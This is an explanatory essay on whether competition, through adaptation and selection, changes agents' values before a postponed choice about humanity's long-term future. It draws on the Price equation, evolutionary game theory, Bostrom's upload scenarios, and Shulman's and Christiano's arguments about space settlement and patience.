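# Whether competition changes what agents value before they choose their future

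## How could earlier competition shape a choice made after it ends?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally. Many longtermists hope that humanity will one day decide deliberately what to do with that future, and many of them would rather not decide yet. They favour a deferred choice, meaning a decision about the long-term future that present people leave to later agents in the hope that those agents will be better placed to make it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists some practical ways to postpone such decisions, including a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there and clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties. But if the later agents compete in the meantime, the competition may change what they want before they choose.

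A hypothetical town owns a meadow in common. Some residents want to plant an orchard there, others want to leave it alone, a few want cottages, and hardly anyone wants a factory. The town is also in a bitter rivalry with two neighbours over the river trade. Everyone agrees that this is a bad time to make a decision that will bind their grandchildren, so they put it off until the rivalry is over.

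That takes fifty years. To keep up with its neighbours, the town leases a corner of the meadow to a brickworks, then a larger one. The school replaces music with bookkeeping. Families who find the place grim move away, and families who like the wages move in. Voters elect councillors who have run kilns and undercut the neighbours' prices, because those people have kept the town solvent. Then the three towns sign a treaty and the river opens to all. The town no longer needs the money or has anyone to fear, and the council takes up the postponed question. After a long and civil debate, the councillors still give the whole meadow to brickmaking, because they admire the works and think a town that leaves land idle has stopped trying.

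Nobody forced that vote. The residents who agreed to wait would still have been dismayed by it.

### Two routes to a future that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi calls an outcome like this on the scale of a civilisation an "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition between actors drives the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he compared it with more familiar ways the future could go badly: everyone dies, powerful people choose something bad, or powerful non-human agents do. In an evolutionary future, many capable agents exist, but none of them chose the direction.

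The comparison is with what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competitive process began, had they been able to choose. A compromise that leaves everyone half satisfied still counts as chosen if it is within the range of bargains those actors might have struck. So does a world full of competition that someone set up deliberately, as when firms compete for customers and politicians for votes. Calling a future evolutionary doesn't mean it is bad. Assadi also leaves open whether anyone could know enough about distant consequences to choose a future.

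The definition is somewhat loose. Its wording, "would have chosen", excludes cases where a process nobody steered happens to produce something everybody would have wanted, but Assadi told Hear This Idea that he cares mainly about whether a real possibility of choice existed. The town fits both versions, since its residents neither steered the outcome nor would have wanted it. Assadi was firmer that the question is what people would have chosen beforehand, because whoever lives in the eventual world will probably think it reasonable. The council's approval of its brickworks in year fifty is therefore no evidence that the residents of year zero got what they wanted.

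Assadi describes two routes to such a future. In one, competition creates a lasting equilibrium. So far, new technology has kept upsetting such equilibria. The industrial revolution, for instance, transformed the farming societies that had displaced hunter-gatherers. But if technology stops advancing, the practices that are advantageous at that point may stay advantageous indefinitely. In the town's case, the rivalry would never end. The council would keep leasing out the meadow every year, perhaps hating it, and would never hold the postponed meeting.

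On the other route, competition changes what the actors value. The rivalry ends and the meeting takes place, but the rivalry has already shaped the people who attend. This possibility is more awkward for anyone who hopes to wait, because everyone would think that waiting had worked, whereas a permanent equilibrium would visibly defeat that hope. The discussion from here on concerns this possibility.

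Assadi's examples, which he admits are highly speculative, involve populations that could change much faster than a town. Digital minds, which run on computers, might be easy to copy and edit. Uncontrolled competition might lead them to concentrate better, enjoy their work more or dread underperforming, and to lose traits that did not help them compete. In the interview, he suggested that they could lose an interest in music, though he didn't think this especially likely. His other example is settlers spreading through space. Those who used all their resources to copy themselves and claim territory would gain on those who used some for anything else, and because nothing can travel faster than light, the first to reach a region might hold a lasting advantage there. If either population later stopped competing and deliberated about its future, the deliberators would be the devoted workers or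 the replicators that competition had favored.

### What changes back when the pressure stops

Here, an agent's values are what it wants for its own sake, as opposed to what circumstances force it to do. Competitive pressure exists when those who act in certain ways gain resources, numbers or influence at the expense of those who do not. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said that new technology only makes new practices possible, while military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. Once one group adopts an advantageous practice, he said, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

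Competition can affect households in the town differently even when they vote the same way. A councillor who loves the meadow might vote to lease it out because the town cannot otherwise pay its debts. She is acting against her values, but they haven't changed, so she moves to cancel the lease on the day the towns sign the treaty. By then the meadow may already be a clay pit that can't be filled quickly.

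Her son at first voted the same way for the same reason. Twenty years of managing the works have made him proud of it, and he now sees an empty field as a waste. This is adaptation, a change in the values of an agent or lineage itself through habit, training, imitation or, for agents capable of it, self-modification. The treaty removes his original reason for backing the brickworks, but his new values still give him a reason to back it.

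Selection is a change in a population's values that happens because holders of some values grow in number or power faster than others. It can change what a town's council values even if no one in the town changes their mind. The family next door liked quiet and left in year ten, and the people who bought the house came for the brick trade and are fond of it. Peace will not give these newcomers the values of the family that left.

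Only the councillor's behaviour reverses when the pressure stops. Until then, an observer who had only the voting record could not tell her from her son or her new neighbours. Assadi's remark that an evolutionary future might involve changed preferences, a change in the type of actor that dominates, or large externalities (costs that fall on people who didn't cause them) reflects the same distinction. Changed preferences are adaptation, and a change of dominant actor is what selection produces. Externalities can do damage even if nobody's values change, as when each town's cheap bricks force the others to dig up their own fields.

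Values also change for reasons unrelated to competition. Value drift is any unintended change over time in the values of an agent or lineage, whether or not competition causes it. Assadi gives one ordinary cause, which is that people die and their successors often disagree with them. This would happen even in a town with no neighbours, so succession alone may explain why a town council's values differ from those of earlier generations.

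### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the case against relying on a deferred choice looks like this:

1. Competition persists for a time before the choice.
2. While it lasts, it changes the values of those who will choose, through adaptation, selection or both.
3. The change outlasts the pressure.
4. Later reflection does not undo the change.
5. Therefore the deferred choice reflects the competition.

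The argument needs all four premises, so someone can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. A premise can also be true only to some degree. If fifty years of rivalry had made the councillors only a little fonder of brick, they might have planted the orchard and put a kiln in the corner.

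Showing that the later choice would be worse requires a further claim about which values competition favours. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) starts from the worry that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety. He then argues more generally that when a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice the value. His present-day candidates for such values are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he fears the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. He uses "value erosion" for the possible permanent loss of much of the future's worth through competition. His examples involve two different processes. A government that gives up privacy to keep pace may want it back, as the councillor wants her meadow. The spread of countries,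 companies or AI systems with bad values is selection, and that loss could last after competition ends.

Assadi thinks value erosion is plausible because being good at competing and being morally desirable are different properties, and it would be strange if they matched perfectly. If the best possible future is many times better than a good one, even a modest mismatch could lead to a great loss of value. He does not claim to know how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

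In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Beren Millidge disputes the pessimism. He argues that human values came out of fierce competition. A group whose members cooperate will beat individuals who fight one another, so competition favours affection and kindness, along with the anger that punishes cheats. He suspects that relief from competition mostly produces aimless drift. On this view, the town might have become more public-spirited over its fifty years. But Millidge attaches conditions. Cooperation is the better strategy when agents have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly, remember one another's conduct, and cannot calculate exactly when cheating would go unpunished. He lists several ways in which AI systems might fail to meet these conditions. His argument is a good reason not to equate change with loss,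 but it doesn't refute the five steps, because competition would still have shaped the agents' values even if those values were kind.

### What evidence would bear on the premises

Whether competition will persist is largely a question about economics and politics. Much of modern life seems exempt from competition. Assadi's example, which he concedes is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels even though this probably makes them less competitive. He gives two reasons to doubt that the exemption will last. First, people can indulge their preferences because income per head is far above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, that wealth must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Second, technology has recently changed too quickly for selection to take full effect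 at any one level of technology, and a slowdown would give it time. Findings about limits to growth, fertility and the pace of invention therefore bear on premise 1. So do the prospects for a world government, strong coordination between states or a lasting advantage for defence, any of which might reduce competitive pressure.

*Beyond Existential Risk* is more hopeful, arguing that people in the coming centuries will likely understand evolutionary forces and be able to coordinate to prevent them from dictating a single kind of society. This is a fair reply, but understanding evolutionary forces helps only people who still object to where those forces lead. The reply is therefore strongest if people coordinate early, before the effect described in premise 2 has had long to operate.

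Premise 2 needs evidence about what agents want, and their behaviour under pressure is a poor guide to that. A researcher in the town would ask residents in year zero, and again in year twenty-five, what they would do with the meadow if the neighbours vanished. She would trace who left and who gained seats to separate selection from adaptation. She would also need to compare the town with a similar one upstream that had no rivals, to distinguish the effects of competition from ordinary value drift.

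Testing premise 3 requires observations from after the treaty, preferably of people who grew up in peace. The survival of an institution doesn't necessarily show that people still hold the values behind it. A brickworks may stay open long after anyone cares for bricks, because closing it is expensive or a charter protects it. Assadi mentions political constitutions and features of world religions as having lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. These are good evidence that early decisions can persist, but weaker evidence about whether the values people pick up in a struggle do too.

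Premise 4 is the hardest to test. One approach would be to take groups that had competed under different pressures, give them time and good information, and see whether their views converged. If they did, regardless of the groups' histories, premise 4 would look doubtful. The groups would have to start with different values, though, because three towns that had all learned to love brick would agree for reasons unrelated to its merits. The choosers also can't settle the matter by examining their own satisfaction. The council of year fifty could read the minutes of year zero, follow every argument for the orchard and remain unmoved, but the councillors could not tell from that alone whether they had judged the orchard more wisely or had only stopped liking it.

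## By what mechanisms does competition change values?

During the town's rivalry some people left and others changed their minds, and the council's final vote reflected both. An identity from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, separates the two effects. George Price first used it to describe natural selection among genes and later extended it to every kind of change in a population, as Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*. It gives the change in the average of some trait between two points in time:

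Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a number that measures the trait in one lineage, meaning an agent together with its descendants, copies or successors. The trait could be a value, such as the weight a lineage gives to leisure on a scale from 0 to 1. The population average of z is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average, while Δz is the change in the trait within a lineage. Fitness, w, is the number of members a lineage has at the end of the period for each one it had at the start, and w̄ is the population average of w. E is an average over lineages, weighted by their starting size. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, equals E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive if lineages with more of the trait tend to grow faster than others, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly.

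The covariance term measures selection. Gardner calls the other term transmission, and it collects every change inside a lineage, including adaptation.

Suppose a population consists of two lineages of equal size. The leisurely lineage gives leisure a weight (z) of 0.6 and the busy lineage gives it 0.2, so the average is 0.40. Over one generation the leisurely lineage replaces itself (w = 1.0) and the busy lineage grows by half (w = 1.5), so average fitness is 1.25. E(wz) is (1.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.2)/2 = 0.45, and w̄ times z̄ is 1.25 × 0.40 = 0.50, so the covariance is −0.05. Dividing by 1.25 gives −0.04, so the average weight falls from 0.40 to 0.36, even though nobody has come to care less about leisure. The busy lineage now makes up 60 per cent of the population, and averaging by population share gives the same result, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36.

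Now suppose that each lineage also loses 0.05 by adaptation, perhaps because long hours become a habit. The transmission term is then −0.05, and the average falls to 0.31. Because that term is weighted by w, changes in a growing lineage count for more. A loss of 0.1 in the busy lineage alone would have lowered the average to 0.30, compared with 0.32 for the same loss in the leisurely lineage alone.

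In this example, selection can't push the average below 0.2, however long it continues, because no lineage started with a lower weight. Selection changes only how many agents hold each existing value, so new values have to come from something else. Adaptation can go below 0.2, and it took the busy lineage to 0.15 after one generation.

The size of a lineage can be a weighted total instead of a head count. Gardner notes that a researcher might give some individuals more weight than others, for instance because they are physically larger. When a choice is deferred, the natural weight is each individual's influence over that choice. A family that triples its share of the council's votes then counts as highly fit, even if it never gains a member.

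The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict the next generation. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner cites, compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is useful information for a child who has never seen the game, and that the equation likewise defines selection in a way that doesn't depend on genes. But the equation doesn't identify causes. The transmission term also includes ordinary value drift, so a change in that term doesn't prove that competition caused it.

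### How long selection takes

Suppose a type makes up 1 per cent of a population and its numbers grow by a factor of 1 + s relative to everyone else's in each generation, where s is its advantage. It starts with one member for every 99 others, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1 + s. The type reaches half of the population after t generations, when (1 + s)ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99/ln(1 + s). This takes about 462 generations with a 1 per cent advantage and about 94 with a 5 per cent advantage.

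The time a type takes to reach half the population depends far more on the size of its advantage than on how rare it is at the start. With an advantage of 5 per cent, a type that starts as one in a million reaches half in about 283 generations. That is only three times as long as for a type that starts as one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times more common.

If a human generation lasts 25 years, 94 generations are 2,350 years and 462 are more than 11,000. The advantage would also have to last that long, and new technology keeps changing what is advantageous, as Assadi argues. Differences in birth rates therefore can't explain much of what happened to the town in fifty years. Selection through migration, elections or wealth can be much faster. For example, a fortune that grows 5 per cent faster than its rivals every year goes from 1 per cent of the total to half within a century, because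 each generation is now one year of reinvestment.

### When selection reaches preferences

In a 1997 post, *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a rich future civilisation dominated by people like us. He thought we would probably approve of its choices about space exploration or individual freedom, because its members would share our values. He then asked whether evolutionary pressure would change the distribution of values among our descendants.

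Selection can change how common a value is only if holding that value affects how an agent fares, either by changing what the agent does or by changing how others treat it. For example, a councillor who loves the meadow and a neighbour who loves brick may both vote to lease out the land. If people of the two types also work the same hours, raise as many children and win as many votes, they can compete indefinitely without changing the ratio of one type to the other.

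Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. As *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) summarises it, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness governs how the preferences spread. Agents pursue what they want, but how much they reproduce depends on their material payoff, which may be something different.

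Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, analyzes a game in which two people fish in the same lake. A fisher who puts in effort x while the other puts in effort y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². Each fisher's effort lowers the other's return because it leaves fewer fish. If both are selfish, meaning that each wants only to earn as much as possible, they each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither fisher would want to change alone.

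Now a spiteful fisher arrives, who wants to maximise his own earnings minus half of the other fisher's. Everyone can see that he is like this. He fishes harder, at about 4.52, and a selfish fisher who meets him cuts back to about 3.87 because the lake has less to offer. The payoffs, which follow from Alger's formulas, are:

| Who meets whom | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 16 each |
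| Spiteful and selfish | 16.02 for the spiteful fisher, 14.98 for the selfish one |
| Spiteful and spiteful | 14.81 each |

While spiteful fishers are rare, they nearly always meet selfish ones, so they earn slightly more than the 16 that selfish fishers usually get, and their numbers grow. If these are the only two types, the growth stops when about 13 per cent of fishers are spiteful, because by then they meet one another too often. If fishers can instead attach any weight to the other's earnings, Alger's formula gives a stable weight of −0.2. At that weight everyone is mildly spiteful and earns about 15.6, less than the selfish fishers earned.

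All of this depends on the spite being visible. If it is hidden, the selfish fisher still puts in an effort of 4. The spiteful fisher then chooses 4.5 and earns 15.75, which is less than 16, so his type dies out. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates two effects of a preference. The preference directly lowers its holder's payoff by distorting the holder's own choices, but it can indirectly raise that payoff by changing what the opponent does.

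Visible competition can reward kindness instead of spite. If the minus sign in front of y/2 becomes a plus, each person's effort makes the other's more productive. The stable weight on the partner's earnings is then one third, and partners who care about each other that much earn about 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 for selfish ones. Alger conjectures that such differences might have made families more generous in some regions than in others, since whale hunting in the Arctic rewarded joint effort more than farming did. The general result supports part of Millidge's case that competition can produce kindness. It also limits that case, because whether kindness or spite wins depends on whether each agent's effort makes the others' more or less productive.

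Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed in *Evolution of Preferences* that if players can observe one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it yields the largest total payoff. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, much as if everyone were selfish. An efficient pair on the lake would fish at about 3.3 and earn 16.7 each, so the first result seems to contradict Alger's spiteful fishers.

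The two results probably differ because the models allow different newcomers. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) derive a similar efficiency result from a "secret handshake". Newcomers treat the existing types as those types treat one another, but cooperate fully among themselves. They lose nothing against the majority and gain whenever they meet each other, so they can invade any population that earns less than it could. Alger's newcomers differ from the rest only in how much weight they give to the other's earnings, and no choice of weight lets them do this. Dekel and colleagues also studied games with a finite list of actions, whereas effort on the lake can take any value. Using either result to forecast human values therefore requires first asking which new values could plausibly appear.

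People can also lie about what they want. A mimic who seems committed to cooperation and then cheats benefits from looking trustworthy without having to cooperate. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Cleverer agents can sometimes fool simpler ones, but cleverness is costly. In most games with some way to punish a cheat, an efficient outcome survives only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. That cost is the cost of the extra cleverness divided by the chance that it fools a simple opponent. If the cleverness costs 1 unit and works half the time, the effective cost is 2, and cooperation survives when the gain from cheating is less than 2.

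Selfishness isn't guaranteed to win even if preferences stay hidden. Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that the outcome depends a good deal on who meets whom. Suppose that a rare type meets its own kind with probability r instead of almost never. The stable preference then puts a weight of 1 − r on one's own payoff and a weight of r on the payoff one would get if the other person acted in the same way. When r = 0, this preference is purely selfish. Alger and Weibull call someone with such preferences *Homo moralis*, because the second part resembles Kant's question of what would happen if everyone did the same. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* finds that selfish preferences and efficient ones can each fail to prevail when people choose their partners.

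*Smart Transformations* (2015) concludes that when preferences are hidden and meetings are random, studying preferences "leads to no new results" beyond those from studying behaviour. That is fair if the game never changes, but Alger points out that preferences, unlike fixed strategies, also guide people in completely novel situations. The end of a long rivalry would be such a situation. Two populations that behaved identically on the lake for a thousand years might do very different things with it once neither needed the fish, and selection could not have favoured one over the other beforehand. Whether agents could deliberately hide their values in this way and act on them after the competition is a separate question.

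### How agents come to want something else

Most economic models take what people want as given. In his 1998 survey *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other economic institutions also shape people's wants. Preferences are endogenous if they are partly a product of the system economists are trying to explain. If preferences are endogenous, competition can change values by changing the institutions people live in, without removing anyone.

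Habit is the simplest mechanism, and it is how the councillor's son came to love the brickworks. The work became what he knew how to do, his friends did it too, and he began to judge other people by whether they could do it.

A school can produce the same result in people who never worked at a kiln. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* distinguishes three ways attitudes and preferences spread: from parents to children, from other adults such as teachers and leaders to the young, and between peers. A council under pressure can't easily change what parents teach, but it can replace the music teacher with a bookkeeper. Learners also tend to copy people who succeed at activities such as fishing, hunting or growing yams. If competition determines who counts as successful, it has some influence over whom the young imitate, and they may pick up a successful man's contempt for idle land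 along with his bookkeeping.

Promotion mixes selection with adaptation. Suppose a firm has 100 junior managers, half of whom give leisure a weight of 0.6 and half 0.2. It promotes five from the first group and ten from the second. The average weight is 0.40 among the original juniors and 0.33 among the fifteen new seniors, though nobody's values have changed. This is selection by influence, and it takes one round of promotions. But the remaining juniors can see who was promoted, and some start staying late. A few of them will only be pretending, while others will get used to the longer hours and come to value leisure less.

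An agent can also come to value for its own sake something that was at first only useful. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill gives the example of money, which people first want for what it buys and some come to want for itself. The same happened with the town's bricks. Selling them at first paid for the things the residents cared about, but later the residents came to think that a good council was one that sold a lot of bricks.

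People with very different aims need many of the same things to compete with rivals, such as money, territory, numbers and speed. If means tend to turn into ends, competition could lead agents with nothing in common to develop similar values. Selection can also produce similar values without any agent growing attached to the means. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) observes that most people want sex and children but have no great desire for reproductive success as such, or they would be queueing at sperm banks and egg clinics. If technology and society froze, he expects that humans would evolve preferences better suited to present conditions, perhaps including a direct desire to reproduce or a strong aversion to birth control. Taken far enough, either process might lead agents to value growth for its own sake, which Carl Shulman and Joe Carlsmith call locust values.

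Adaptation can work against selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking songs from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but still forgot details. Songs became simpler in all three versions, along almost identical curves. In the third version, selection favoured complicated songs throughout, but forgetting outweighed it.

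Nettle thinks transmission will almost always matter more in culture than in genetics. The machinery that copies DNA works regardless of the DNA's content, whereas people learn selectively, misremember, and have purposes of their own. So if the town grew steadily fonder of brick, that alone would not show whether brick-lovers were gaining influence or life in the town was making people fond of brick. The town could even grow fonder of brick while the people who loved the meadow were gaining influence.

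Nettle's song example also shows that the same copying can count as either selection or adaptation. Nettle counts a singer's pupils as offspring, so the copying of popular singers appears in the covariance term, as selection. If lineages are instead people and their successors, the copying is adaptation, because the pupil's own values have changed. The total change is the same either way. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* makes the choice less stark by letting people influence one another to different degrees and be both sources and followers. Anyone who claims that "selection" changed a society's values still has to specify who counts as whose parent.

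### Minds that are easy to copy and edit

Human biology slows much of this down. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes roughly a decade and a half to mature. Bostrom contrasts this with uploads, which are hypothetical minds made by scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would be an adult from the start. Bostrom says an upload population could double in days or less. If a generation took one day, a type with a 5 per cent advantage would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about three months, and a type with a 1 per cent advantage would take about fifteen months.

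Editing would also speed up adaptation. An employer who wants a more diligent human worker has to find one or wait for a worker's habits to change. With a digital worker, the employer might be able to edit its mind directly and then copy the result, much as companies now use training to change how a language model behaves. In the Price equation, rapid copying means more rounds of selection per year, and editing allows a large Δz in a single round.

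Bostrom describes two futures in which competition among such minds goes badly. He doesn't claim that either will happen, but uses them to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep leading in good directions because it has so far.

He calls the minds in one scenario the mindless outsourcers. Engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its arithmetic or its command of language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that conform to a common standard work together more easily, so they are worth more. Uploads begin to buy abilities they used to have themselves, and eventually hire "executive-modules" to read their goals and run their affairs. Those who prefer to do their own thinking, like people who grow their own vegetables, are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. The final society might be immensely rich and intricate but contain nobody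 whose welfare matters, because none of the remaining systems is conscious.

Only part of this scenario is a change in values. A taste for doing things oneself disappears by selection, as a taste for leisure did in the two lineages. But an upload that hires an executive module may keep its goals for a long time, since the module's job is to serve them, while losing the mind that could reconsider them. If the postponed choice came up at that stage, plenty of goals might remain with no one to deliberate about them. Bostrom admits that the scenario could fail for technical reasons. The parts of a mind might need to fit together so closely that the most efficient unit is still about the size of a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that.

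In the other scenario, all work and no fun, the minds stay conscious. Humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship gave our ancestors some advantage, but they may give none in a later economy. Perhaps the fittest worker will be one that spends all its time on drab, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The loss of values is more straightforward here, at least if the workers no longer want anything else. If they still want to dance but competition prevents it, they could dance once competition ended. Bostrom allows for both possibilities, suggesting that some agents with richer interests might survive by losing them and others by keeping them permanently suppressed.

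One objection is that play and art survived much competition in the past. An evolutionary explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals, like a peacock's tail. Only a healthy bird can grow the tail, and perhaps only a clever and well-fed person can be a poet. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this to preserve play and art. First, many such displays attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without mating. Second, advanced minds could hire auditors to inspect them directly and certify their qualities, as lenders already look at bank statements and ignore expensive watches. Third, hard-to-fake signals aren't always worth having, as in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

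If the auditors could read preferences, selection would also act on differences that identical behaviour had hidden. Human employers mostly see what their workers do, so a worker who dreams of meadows can keep the job. An employer who could see the dream might hire someone without it, even if both would do the same work. But readable preferences would also make promises more believable, which could help minds that wanted to cooperate, so we can't tell from the theory of visible preferences whether the result would be better or worse. Copying also complicates the prediction, because copies of one mind that dealt mainly with one another would have a high r, which in Alger and Weibull's model favours agents who ask what would happen if the other did the same. Nothing in the model extends that consideration to minds of another type.

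Digital minds' values could change even if they copied themselves perfectly. Bostrom thinks they could come very close to perfect copying, since an upload can check several times that a copy matches the original before running it. This would remove random errors, but a faithful copy can still learn, mature, meet new ideas or install a new ability that interacts with its old motives in ways nobody foresaw. Selection would also continue even if no individual changed, and the figures of 94 and 462 generations already assume perfect copying. Bostrom expects that at least some people alive now would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to make more. A population that started with a few of them would end up consisting mostly of their copies.

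This can affect a later choice even if the others don't die out. Bostrom distinguishes agents who lose their resources and go extinct from those who survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of the population. Suppose a million minds with a love of music keep their numbers and values, while a million others without it double in number every month. After a year, the music-lovers could all still take part in the postponed decision, but together they would have only about one in four thousand votes.

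## Could an agent compete now and act on its values later?

The music-lovers could have given up music for the year, copied themselves as fast as the other minds, and gone back to music afterwards. Selection could not then have favoured either group, and each would have kept half the votes.

The main reply to the worry about deferred choice is that an agent could compete now and act on its values later. On this view, competitors may all have to act alike while they compete, but they need not end up wanting the same things. If that is right, premise 2 of the argument is false, and whoever makes the postponed choice can still want what they wanted at the start.

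### Expanding first and building later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, set out a version of this reply in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were certain to capture almost everything, nobody could do much to prevent the waste. But if the two civilisations split the universe evenly, the result would be half as good, by Eudaimonian standards, as having all of it.

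Shulman expects something very close to an even split, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at almost top speed and wait to build until they have reached the most distant galaxies. Both sides would send out self-replicating probes, each with engines, fuel, a factory, and an AI system with a vast store of astronomical and technical data. An extra instruction to create happy lives at the end might enlarge that store, itself a small part of the probe, by a billionth. Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and, at close to the speed of light, arrive about four days late. Meteorites and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more than this delay.

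The instruction could leave a happy life undefined and tell the probes to obey later orders sent out behind the frontier. The people at home could then keep deliberating while the probes travelled.

A harder problem is that colonists may be able to spread faster by wasting resources. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argued that if nothing travels faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Those who dismantled whole solar systems to go slightly faster might get ahead of the others and leave little behind. Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would do this too at first, since burning one star system early can help them win many others. The incentive then weakens as the universe fills up. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years permanently out of reach, so settlers who arrive at the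 last accessible galaxies have no reason to burn them to travel further.

Shulman's argument holds only if the race ends and the settlers can keep what they have claimed once they stop racing. Their instructions must also survive the journey. Finally, they must value something that can wait, such as happy lives in distant galaxies, rather than something that can't, such as the town's meadow.

### When one per cent matters

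Suppose the handicap is 1 per cent instead of a trillionth. If the two civilisations expand into separate regions of space, the slower one gets 99 per cent as far in every direction. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so it gets 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, of its rival's volume. This ratio stays the same however long the expansion lasts, because falling behind doesn't slow a civilisation further.

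Losses accumulate when growth feeds on itself, as it does in an economy that reinvests its output or a population of minds that copy themselves. If two sides start at the same size and one's growth factor is 1 per cent smaller in every period, that side will be half its rival's size after 69 periods and about 0.7 per cent of it after 500. Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the next year, but is much less likely to survive for decades. He thinks people who claim to care about the distant future should therefore attend to competition more than others do, and complains that most of them attend to it less.

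Physical limits rule out some of the worst cases. A population that doubled 500 times would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For a 1 per cent handicap to compound over 500 periods, the population must grow much more slowly, or its total must stay constant while some lineages replace others. Replacement at a constant total is more worrying because it can go on indefinitely.

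Settling space could also resemble compound growth if both civilisations share one frontier. Suppose they advance in hops, and a handicap slightly reduces the number of new sites one of them claims at each hop. The handicap compounds with every hop, so the length of a hop matters a great deal. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, notes that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas its own model of long-range colonisation has few. Crossing 5 billion light years takes 500 hops of 10 million light years, or 500 million hops of 10 light years. The table gives the handicapped side's final size relative to its rival's, if they started out equal.

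| Handicap per hop | After 500 hops | After 500 million hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.99% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a trillion | over 99.99% | 99.95% |

Shulman's penalty of a trillionth is therefore small enough even for very short hops, but it covers only carrying an instruction. A civilisation that declined to burn some star systems, or stopped at each site to check that its probes still had the right values, could easily face a penalty thousands of times larger. Shulman also concedes that if accessible space were infinite, any penalty would eventually be too large, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them.

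### Selection for patience

Shulman's case depends on details of space travel. A year later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He rejects the common expectation that competition will gradually remove empathy and leave only self-interest. He argues that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has just as much reason to survive, gather resources and defend them as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, since neither can safely let the other expand unopposed.

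History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. One is that animals seldom reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them appetites that lead them to multiply. Similarly, he says, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want to expand for some further purpose find it hard to do so without compromising that purpose. The other is that people can't pass on their values accurately. A foundation, for instance, has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values typical of the labour market. Christiano argues that if machines or organisations could plan properly and pass on their values intact, selection would not favour one set of goals over another.

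Christiano makes an exception for patience. Suppose two fortunes earn the same return, but one owner spends 1 per cent of hers every year and the other spends nothing. Relative to the saver's fortune, the spender's is again multiplied by 0.99 each year, so after 500 years it is less than 1 per cent as large. He expects the same pattern in politics, where people who care about the government of the next century will build influence instead of seeking victories today. In a thousand years, he thinks, the most influential people will be those who now care what happens in a thousand years, and preferences about one's own near future will have mostly died out.

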